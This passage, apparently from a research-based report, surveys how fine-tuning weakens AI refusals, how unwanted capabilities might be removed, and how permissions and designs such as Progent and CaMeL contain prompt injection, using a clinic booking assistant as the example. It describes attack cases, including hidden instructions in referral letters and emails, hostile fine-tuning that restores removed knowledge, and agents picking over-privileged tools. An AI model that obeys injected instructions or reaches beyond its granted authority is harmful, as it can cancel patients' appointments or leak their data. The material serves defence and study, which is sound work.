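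The results for LoRA are more worrying in practice. LoRA is a common, cheaper form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Yunis and colleagues used it for scoping. After training on 100 examples, Llama complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests. After 5,000, it complied with 44.8%, but its knowledge score was still 65.30%, so anyone who didn't test its refusals would miss the problem. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose only from 7.27% to 9.09% under the same training, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

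Guo and colleagues used general instructions rather than examples of a single job. Evidence from specialised models is more mixed:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the general models they came from, in conversations in Japanese. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of models became consistently safer and three became less safe.
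- *TRIDENT* (2025) found some of the lowest safety scores among models for law and finance. The legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's question and suggested a workaround.
- *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that even training on school maths problems substantially weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data did.

Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even in models trained on the most upvoted replies to chemistry questions on an online forum, though less than in models trained on the most downvoted replies. This suggests that accurate data is not always safe, but the result is weaker than the collapse of refusals, which many groups have now seen.

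Models seem to retain their knowledge of what is harmful after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model still produced an internal signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its original leaning toward refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in audio models, which still detected harm but refused less.

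Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen a narrow deployment's scope limit while weakening the trained refusal behind it. Suppose again, for illustration, that the two fail independently and that rates from these separate experiments apply to one assistant. With only the one-sentence prompt, 72% of unseen requests get past the scope limit and the original Llama complies with 6.2% of harmful ones, so about 4.5% of dangerous requests succeed. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the first figure to 48%, but if it also raised the second to 44.8%, about 21.5% of dangerous requests to the clinic's assistant would succeed, almost five times as many as before. With circuit breakers, only 4% would get past the scope limit, so about 1.8% would succeed even with the weakened refusals.

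Scoping probably does better than the middle figure, because half of its training examples are refusals and Guo's data contained none. Yunis and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so their results can't confirm this. But Guo and colleagues found that ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

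Suppliers may also be able to repair refusals without further training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compute a "refusal direction", the average difference between the original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and write it back into the specialised model's weights. Before the repair, their medical version of Llama-2 refused all 100 plain harmful requests in one test, but an automated attack that searches for effective wording succeeded 31% of the time. Testing only plain requests would therefore have missed the weakness. A simple form of the repair cut the attack's success rate to 4%.

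Deliberately removing a model's refusals in one area can also weaken them in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing in specific domains such as cybersecurity, and found that this could cause misalignment elsewhere. A company, such as a security firm, that wants a specialised assistant to answer questions a general chatbot would decline therefore needs to test it well beyond its speciality.

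## Can the capabilities a task does not need be removed?

If a model has really lost a skill, a little further training should not bring it back. Researchers use this to test whether a skill was removed or only hidden. They fine-tune the model on examples of the skill and measure how fast it improves. Almost any model can learn a skill with enough training, so they compare its learning speed with that of a model that never had the skill. If the model that supposedly lost the skill learns much faster, the skill was still in its weights and had only been suppressed.

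Further training can restore the removed capabilities in most treated models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and often far fewer, could undo existing safeguards, including unlearning. (In each step, training adjusts the model's weights to a small batch of examples.) In the same study, even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon disabled circuit breakers, which scramble a model's processing of chosen material. If a supplier made a model unlearn virology and a clinic then fine-tuned it on booking transcripts, some of the virology might come back without anyone intending it.

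Testing a model's answers can't show whether a capability has been removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one picked it up quickly, while the English-only one learned it slowly. A third model, which had learned to copy the English-only model starting from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same pattern when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

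Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues require a similar test before a safety case can rely on a model's inability to do something harmful. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a capability is gone than fast relearning is that it remains, because someone else may have a training recipe that recovers it faster. Lee and colleagues therefore tried several learning rates and reported the one that recovered the most capability.

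### Narrow skills from broad training

A developer could avoid having to remove capabilities by training a model only on the job it will do. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows how this can fail on an artificial task in which a complex skill builds on simpler ones.

Each input is a string of ones and zeros with two parts, the control bits and the task bits. Each control bit stands for a small group of task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must output the parity of its group, which is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. When several control bits are on, it must output the parity of all their groups together. The network is not given a list of which task bits belong to which group.

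If one group of bits is 1, 0, 0 and another is 1, 1, 0, their parities are 1 and 0. Together they contain three ones, so the combined parity is 1. A network that has already computed the two separate parities can compute the combined one without using the six bits again, since an odd number plus an even number is odd.

The main experiment used four groups of four bits each, scattered among 64 task bits. The composite skill was the parity of all 16 bits in those groups. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple skills and the composite one, with only a fifth of the examples showing the composite task. Twenty-seven of these networks learned the composite skill within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

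Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. This gives some idea of why finding four small groups and then combining them is so much easier, although networks don't search through the possibilities one by one.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks' first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. In support of this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite skill, and they took much longer. Widening that layer to give the network about as many weights as the two-layer version didn't help, as only 16 of 40 learned it.

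A booking assistant probably also needs broad training. To handle a patient's request for "the Thursday after my daughter's exams", it has to understand dates, families and ordinary English, which a network is unlikely to learn from a few thousand booking transcripts alone. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on large amounts of text. AlphaFold also did well with data from one domain. Broad training is sometimes necessary for a narrow skill, and this seems most likely when the job involves open-ended conversation.

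### Cutting a general model down

A developer who needs broad training can train a general model first and then delete the capabilities the task doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether this is so, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity skills and tried to keep only one. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the error on the wanted skill, deleted the neurons that mattered least, and briefly retrained the network on the wanted skill. Often they could still recover some of the unwanted skill afterwards. The amount varied between networks, and in some cases deleting neurons removed the unwanted skill.

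An extra penalty during training worked better. If g is the group of weights that belong to one neuron, the penalty is

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty, and a neuron whose weights are all zero adds nothing. Training on the wanted skill with this penalty therefore tends to shut down whole neurons that the skill does not need. Michaud and colleagues could then prune more heavily and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

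The researchers got a less clear result with a language model. They tried to narrow Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that anyone can download, to predicting Python code. Pruning the model and retraining it on Python took less data than training a new model of the same size and quality, or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. But it hardly mattered which parts they pruned. In one comparison, they deleted the half of the neurons and the fifth of the channels carrying information between layers that seemed least relevant to Python. Retraining brought the model's prediction error back to its original level of about 1.3 nats. When they deleted the same amount at random, the error at the same point in retraining was 1.301 nats.

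This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that their method could find. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what the pruned models could do outside Python, and they list this as a limitation. A pruned model that writes good Python may have lost its knowledge of virology or kept much of it. Although the experiment is good evidence that pruning makes a model smaller, it provides little evidence about whether pruning makes the model safer.

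If a general model is a large collection of specialised circuits, a developer should in principle be able to extract the few that a task needs. But if its abilities come from one unified algorithm, it may be hard to make a narrow model that does the task as well as the general one.

### Deleting one skill

Pruning can also target the unwanted skill directly. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, give each neuron n the score

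Score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

where I is the neuron's average activity, ignoring sign, on text that shows the unwanted skill ("forget") or on other text ("retain"), and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on computer code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3, so it goes before a neuron that is equally active on both. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated the process.

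In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, lowering accuracy on code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on general text by 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. All the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the method needs little computing power. But a clinic would notice a 20% loss on general text, and a model that keeps a fifth of its coding accuracy hasn't lost the skill.

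Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not test how quickly the skill returns, because retraining large models is costly. The Llama experiment gives some reason to doubt their expectation, because there too targeted pruning initially had a different effect from random pruning, and the difference disappeared with retraining. An attacker who retrained the pruned OPT model on code might undo much of the damage.

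### Copying behaviour into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues' third model, which started from random weights, suggests a better method. A developer first uses ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted skill, which remains hidden in the weights, and then distils the result into a new model with random weights. The new model learns from the old model's outputs, which no longer show the skill.

In tests of three unlearning methods, models that were distilled after unlearning relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it. One method raises the model's error on unwanted text while keeping it low elsewhere, and another makes its predictions on such text as uninformative as possible. The third, RMU, pushes the model's activations on unwanted text toward a random direction. Distillation worked less well when unlearning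 had already damaged the original model. After RMU, for example, the model's accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep was only 62%.

Someone has to label less than 0.01% of the training data for this, whereas filtering requires a judgment on all of it. On the other hand, the developer has to train a whole new model. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model instead of starting afresh:

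θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

Here θ_suppressed is the set of weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains some noise. Distillation then repairs the model. More damage takes longer to repair but makes the hidden skill harder to recover. At its strongest, this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation.

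Those results come from small models and simple skills. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, using test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks. The method slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training, and expect developers with more computing power to do better.

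Michaud and colleagues found pruning more efficient than distillation for making a small specialist model, but they did not measure what other abilities remained. Pruning is probably also more likely to leave unwanted abilities behind, because a pruned model keeps many of its original weights, while a distilled model can start with none of them.

### Reserving part of the network

A developer can also decide before training where in the network a skill should end up, and delete that part later. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). For each example, training computes a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes so that the skill is learned in the chosen part. Developers choose which parts to reserve by relying on intuition and keeping what works, as they do when designing a network.

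Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version called selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Text with an uncertain label changes all the weights in the normal way.

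After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Some labelling mistakes do less harm with gradient masking than with filtering. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill, and left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Filtering became much less effective as soon as a few Spanish stories slipped through, while gradient masking declined more slowly. The unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, apparently because those weights already handled Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, the model's English was somewhat worse than with filtering.

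They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. To match the general knowledge of an ordinary model, it needed about 6% more computation. They also measured how much biology text it took to restore the original performance, counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads:

| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
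| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Gradient masking resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge for as long as the stricter filter did, and it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It is also commercially attractive because the developer has the complete model until the last step, which removes the targeted knowledge. One training run could produce a full version for vetted laboratories and a version without biology for clinics.

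### Leaving the material out of training

In larger models, the strongest evidence is for filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out text related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the final stage and put some back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

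The filtered models were tested on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate dangerous knowledge. In the original test, choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so questions that other models could answer from the options alone were removed. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their knowledge of unrelated subjects.

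The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as other safeguards withstood. But that is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used in the original training, and the attack took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect getting good data to be the bigger obstacle, because the test questions and training text they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

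Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that when the threshold of O'Brien's classifier is low enough to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the closely related subject of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

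With the blank marker, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computation only to about a 30th. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a model that had undergone unlearning.

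It is unclear whether this will hold for frontier models. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter misses could matter more. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model is tiny by current standards. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

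### What filtering leaves behind

A model can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave models each one with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. For a clinic, this weakness is less serious than it sounds, because a user who pastes in a virology paper already has the paper. The model could still explain the paper to the user, so limiting message length would help.

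Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests can arise without any particular fact. If they are right, filtering can keep knowledge from a would-be poisoner but can't be relied on to stop a misaligned model from deceiving people.

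Skills such as programming and planning are probably harder to filter out than virology because they are useful in so many legitimate jobs. The trade-off in Pochinkov and Schoots's coding experiment also suggests that removing them might remove many other capabilities. Removal therefore looks more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks or loss of control.

Sometimes the job needs a little of the unwanted knowledge. A clinic's booking assistant with no knowledge of medicine would be poor at suggesting a dose, as intended, but it still has to recognise that chest pain is urgent. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, so filtered models can apparently still recognise the subject. Telling an emergency from a routine complaint takes more than recognising the subject, and the clinic would have to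 test whether the assistant can do it.

The clinic can't do any of this to a model it rents, so it would have to rely on a supplier. Training a separate model for each customer's job would be far too expensive for the supplier, but it could more easily train one model without virology and offer it to all the customers who have no use for the subject. The clinic's assistant could still write poems and Python scripts, but it would be much less useful to someone planning a biological attack.

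### Limiting the model for each request

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose a way to limit a model's abilities without retraining a separate model for each job. They extend the security rule of least privilege to the calculations inside the model. A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, B and A, and let the deployer choose how much of each to use:

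W(g) = B_g A_g

B_g consists of the first g columns of B, and A_g consists of the first g rows of A. The setting g therefore limits the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions its output can take.

Suppose the columns of B are (1, 2) and (1, −1), and the rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1). With g = 1, the layer uses only the first column and the first row:

W(1) = [1 1; 2 2]

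(The semicolon separates the rows.) With g = 2, it adds the product of the second column and the second row, [1 −1; −1 1], which gives

W(2) = [2 0; 1 3]

With g = 2, the layer turns the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) into (6, 6) and (2, 10). With g = 1, it turns both into (4, 8), because its output then depends only on the sum of the two numbers. No later calculation can recover the difference between the inputs, whatever the prompt.

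Simply cutting down an existing model's matrices in this way ruins the model. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the two factors, training the model at every step both at its full setting and at a lower one chosen at random. The resulting model works at many settings, and the deployer can switch between them at any time.

Rauba and colleagues first tested small models on three simple puzzles. At its full rank of 2,048, Pythia-1B could almost always tell whether one string of letters contained another, but at rank 128 it was right only 76% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B still got at least 96% right on all three puzzles at rank 128. A low rank therefore doesn't prove that a particular ability is gone, and Rauba and colleagues don't assume that any rank corresponds to a particular ability.

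To control this more selectively, they lowered the rank only in certain parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They searched over combinations and found settings that made the model worse at chemistry, or at both chemistry and biology, while preserving its performance in the other subjects they tested. This is closer to what a clinic would want, although the model is very small and multiple-choice questions are a weak test of practical skill.

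Rauba and colleagues also checked whether a low rank prevents the model from computing an answer or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of solving a puzzle about matching brackets. At high ranks, the model wrote the poem, but a simple probe could still read the puzzle's answer from its activations. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did little better than chance. This is good evidence that a low enough rank can stop the model from computing the answer, at least for that puzzle. They lowered the rank across the model for this check, so it doesn't show that the more selective settings for chemistry work the same way.

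In some of the tests, the software raised g whenever the model was uncertain, which saves computation on easy requests. This is a poor rule for preventing misuse, because a difficult question about viruses might give the user access to the model's full abilities. A clinic should instead set one maximum g for the whole role, low enough to suppress the abilities the role doesn't need but high enough to handle bookings.

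The deployer keeps the full weights and can raise g again at any time. Anyone who steals them gets the whole model, and Rauba and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or persistent prompting may recover suppressed abilities. Their method is closer to a permission enforced inside the model than to removal. It might protect a clinic against its users, but it can't support a claim that the model is safe regardless of who has the weights.

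## Can permissions hold a model to its task?

A clinic that rents a model can't change its weights, but it controls what happens to the model's output. If the model writes "Cancel appointment 812", the clinic's own software has to carry out the command, and that software can block it. The rule for when to block a command is least privilege, which *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. They also wrote in 1975 that the default should be no access.

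### What a calendar permission leaves possible

Suppose the clinic's calendar has 4,000 future appointments. The quickest way to connect the assistant to it is to give the assistant a receptionist's login. If a user gets the model to ignore its instructions, the model can read or cancel all 4,000 appointments.

The clinic could instead write three small functions, for listing free slots, booking one and canceling one, and let the assistant call nothing else. The first returns times without names. The other two take the patient's identity from her login, not from the model, so they can change only her appointments. Even if the model ignores its system prompt completely, it can affect only one patient's appointments per conversation. A cap of five changes per conversation keeps it from filling the calendar with false bookings. Blocking network access stops it from sending data elsewhere, and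 a spending cap limits its use for free programming help, which people got from Chipotle's chatbot.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the levels at which such limits work: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the call applies to, how much data it returns, and how much authority an agent can pass to a helper. A "calendar only" rule covers only the first level, and giving the model the receptionist's login would also satisfy it. Most of the protection in the example comes from restricting whose appointments the functions can change and what they return.

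The remaining damage comes mostly from what the assistant says. It can tell a patient that her appointment has moved when it hasn't, persuade her that chest pain can wait, or ask for her bank details. A permitted action can also be wrong. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that the evidence behind it may be out of date, as when the assistant books a slot that someone else took a minute earlier.

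Patient details can leak through a channel the clinic meant to allow. If the assistant writes its own confirmation emails, an attacker may get it to put sensitive data in one that looks routine. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this weakness in systems that simply permit email. The clinic can prevent most of these leaks by having ordinary software fill in a fixed template and send it to the address on file.

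### Instructions hidden in the data

In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that its deployer or user never intended. The attack is direct if the user types the instructions, and indirect if someone hides them in material the model reads while doing its job, such as a web page or an email. For example, a clinic's AI assistant that reads referral letters could receive one with an instruction in white text to cancel a doctor's appointments for the week. The model reads both the letter and the clinic's instructions as text, and may not reliably tell them apart.

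Developers can train models to resist prompt injections, but Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this training has the wrong target. For example, whether a command to delete user 7731 is harmful depends on who gave it and what that person is allowed to delete, and the command contains neither fact. They cite a test in which a model trained to reject injections carried out disguised account deletions in 78% of attacks, although the original model had refused. They conclude that training can't make actions safe, and that software outside the model has to check each action against the authority the user granted.

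The case for outside checks is good, but the claim about training seems too strong. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), none of 949 injection attempts against GPT-5.5 with no added defence succeeded. However, those attempts came from a fixed set. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests often greatly overstate how well defences work, and that requests which leave the choice of action to a document are the most exposed.

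### Checking every call against written rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checking program between an agent and its tools. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and the program blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. But the right policy may depend on things the agent learns only while working.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists:

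1. A language model reads the request and writes a first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes adding the tools for this. Because the change widens the policy, it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The new policy allows Slack messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
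4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy-writing model falls for it and proposes adding the email tool, this would again widen the policy, and the approver can refuse.
5. The agent tries to send the inbox anyway. No rule allows the call, so the program blocks it, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

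A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A logic solver checks whether a change widens the set of allowed calls, so the decision isn't left to a language model that has read the attacker's text. Between approvals, the set can only shrink.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 tasks in banking, travel, team chat and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test, ASB. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results come from a deliberately weak setting in which the software approved every change that widened the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

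Progent doesn't restrict what the agent writes to the user, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The booking assistant's narrow role helps reduce these mistakes. Unlike an office agent, which faces a new task every time, it does the same few things all day, so the clinic can write one short policy, test it thoroughly and never let the model widen it. Progent supports fixed rules like these, and rules written for a single task can't override them.

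### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. It uses two language models, or two copies of one. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, the planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The other model, which is quarantined, reads the untrusted material but has no access to sensitive tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a call that would send private data to the wrong person.

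Suppose a patient asks for an appointment that fits her referral letter. The planner might write a program with four steps: open the letter, ask the quarantined model which specialty the letter names, look up free slots in that specialty, and show them to the patient. If the letter also contains hidden text ordering the system to cancel a doctor's appointments for the week, the order won't be carried out because the program has no step for canceling anything. At worst, the hidden text can make the quarantined model name the wrong specialty.

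Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. In the attacks that still worked, one agent had copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, which treated the text as a trusted request. Sending such text through a separate channel stopped all of these remaining attacks. Most of CaMeL's improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against them 36.1% and 24.6% of the time, compared with only 1.5% for Claude Fable 5.

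On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an empty file can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simpler defences.

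A booking assistant would probably lose less, since its plans hardly vary. But CaMeL's planner treats the user's request as trusted, and at the clinic the user may be the attacker. If a stranger asks the assistant to cancel all of a doctor's appointments for the week, the planner may write a program that does it. CaMeL protects an honest patient from a malicious letter, but the clinic still needs fixed rules about whose appointments each user can change.

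### What the defences still allow

A low attack success rate may only mean that the model ignored the attacks, in which case the defence may never have had to block anything. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore presented defences directly with tool calls that a task did not need, and recorded which calls each defence would have allowed.

In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after a letter from the landlord. The agent has to change scheduled payment 7, but an attacker wants it to change payment 6 and send the money to him. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that only names permitted tools must allow both or neither.

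Sharma and colleagues gave each unneeded call a weight w of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone could undo it and whether it affected other people or money. Their measure of excess privilege is

(sum of w over the unneeded calls that the defence allows) / (sum of w over all unneeded calls)

If a defence blocks ten harmless reads of weight 1 but allows one transfer of weight 27, it scores 27/37, or 73%. The results for five defences, with Claude Sonnet 5 making or informing the decisions, were:

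| Defence | Excess privilege left open | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Permission Assistant and Auto mode have a model judge each call, while AC4A writes one policy at the start of each task. For comparison, a perfect list of the tools each task needed left 35.5% open with no limits on arguments, and 0.2% when it also fixed the arguments. This strongly supports writing the clinic's rules about particular patients and slots, not just about the calendar.

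The differences among the first four defences are too small to rank them, and about 73% of the labels for needed and unneeded calls rest on the researchers' own rules, without confirmation from AgentDojo. The differences in completed tasks are much larger. Progent didn't lower task completion in this test, while AC4A lowered it by 35 points, although both left almost the same amount of privilege open. Tight permissions therefore don't have to make an agent much less useful. The results for CaMeL also complicate the idea that stronger models cope better with it, because it lowered task completion by only 4.1 points with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

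### Why grants come out too broad

Companies often give an agent every permission its role might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the excess in a fictional company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed increased the reduction to 84.4%. But 21% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set for practical use. The 84.4% also includes permissions the system removed by mistake.

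The clinic mostly avoids this trade-off, because its assistant's role is hardly broader than any one of its tasks. An office assistant told to "sort out the conference" might need the travel budget, the staff calendar or someone's passport number, and nobody can say in advance which of these it will need. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. To find out whether a doctor works on Thursdays, the clinic's assistant could look for free slots or read the doctor's whole diary. The second plan requires permission to read the whole diary, even though the assistant could answer the question without it.

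Asking a language model to write the permissions doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test, AuthBench, in which leading models both withheld access a task needed and granted access it didn't need. Telling such a model to be stricter or more generous would fix one mistake but worsen the other.

Convenience explains many of the remaining broad grants. People value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to connect many tools at the start. Coding agents routinely inherit the files, passwords and network access of whoever installs them. Even a grant that was right at first can outlast its purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a file for one step but keeps access to it for the rest of the job.

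Models sometimes use more powerful tools than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three of the six had more power than the task needed. Six models, in more than 30% of their tasks, chose a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones. In the healthcare tasks, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.6% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Temporary errors made models more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five tasks, but in 35 after two narrow tools had failed.

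Labelling each tool with its level of privilege helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues combined such labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. They recommend using this in addition to enforcement. A clinic can do better by never connecting the powerful tools, so that the model can't choose them.

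The clinic could find unneeded permissions with a method that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply to coding agents in *Aletheia*. They remove one permission at a time, rerun the task, and flag the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its tests. The clinic could do the same by replaying a month of bookings on a copy of its calendar. The replay would have to include rare cases, such as a parent booking for a child, or the clinic would remove permissions that a few patients depend on.

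### Asking a person first

The clinic can also require a receptionist to approve certain actions. A receptionist who had to approve only the urgent bookings, perhaps 20 a day, would be more likely to read them properly than one who had to approve all 990 requests.

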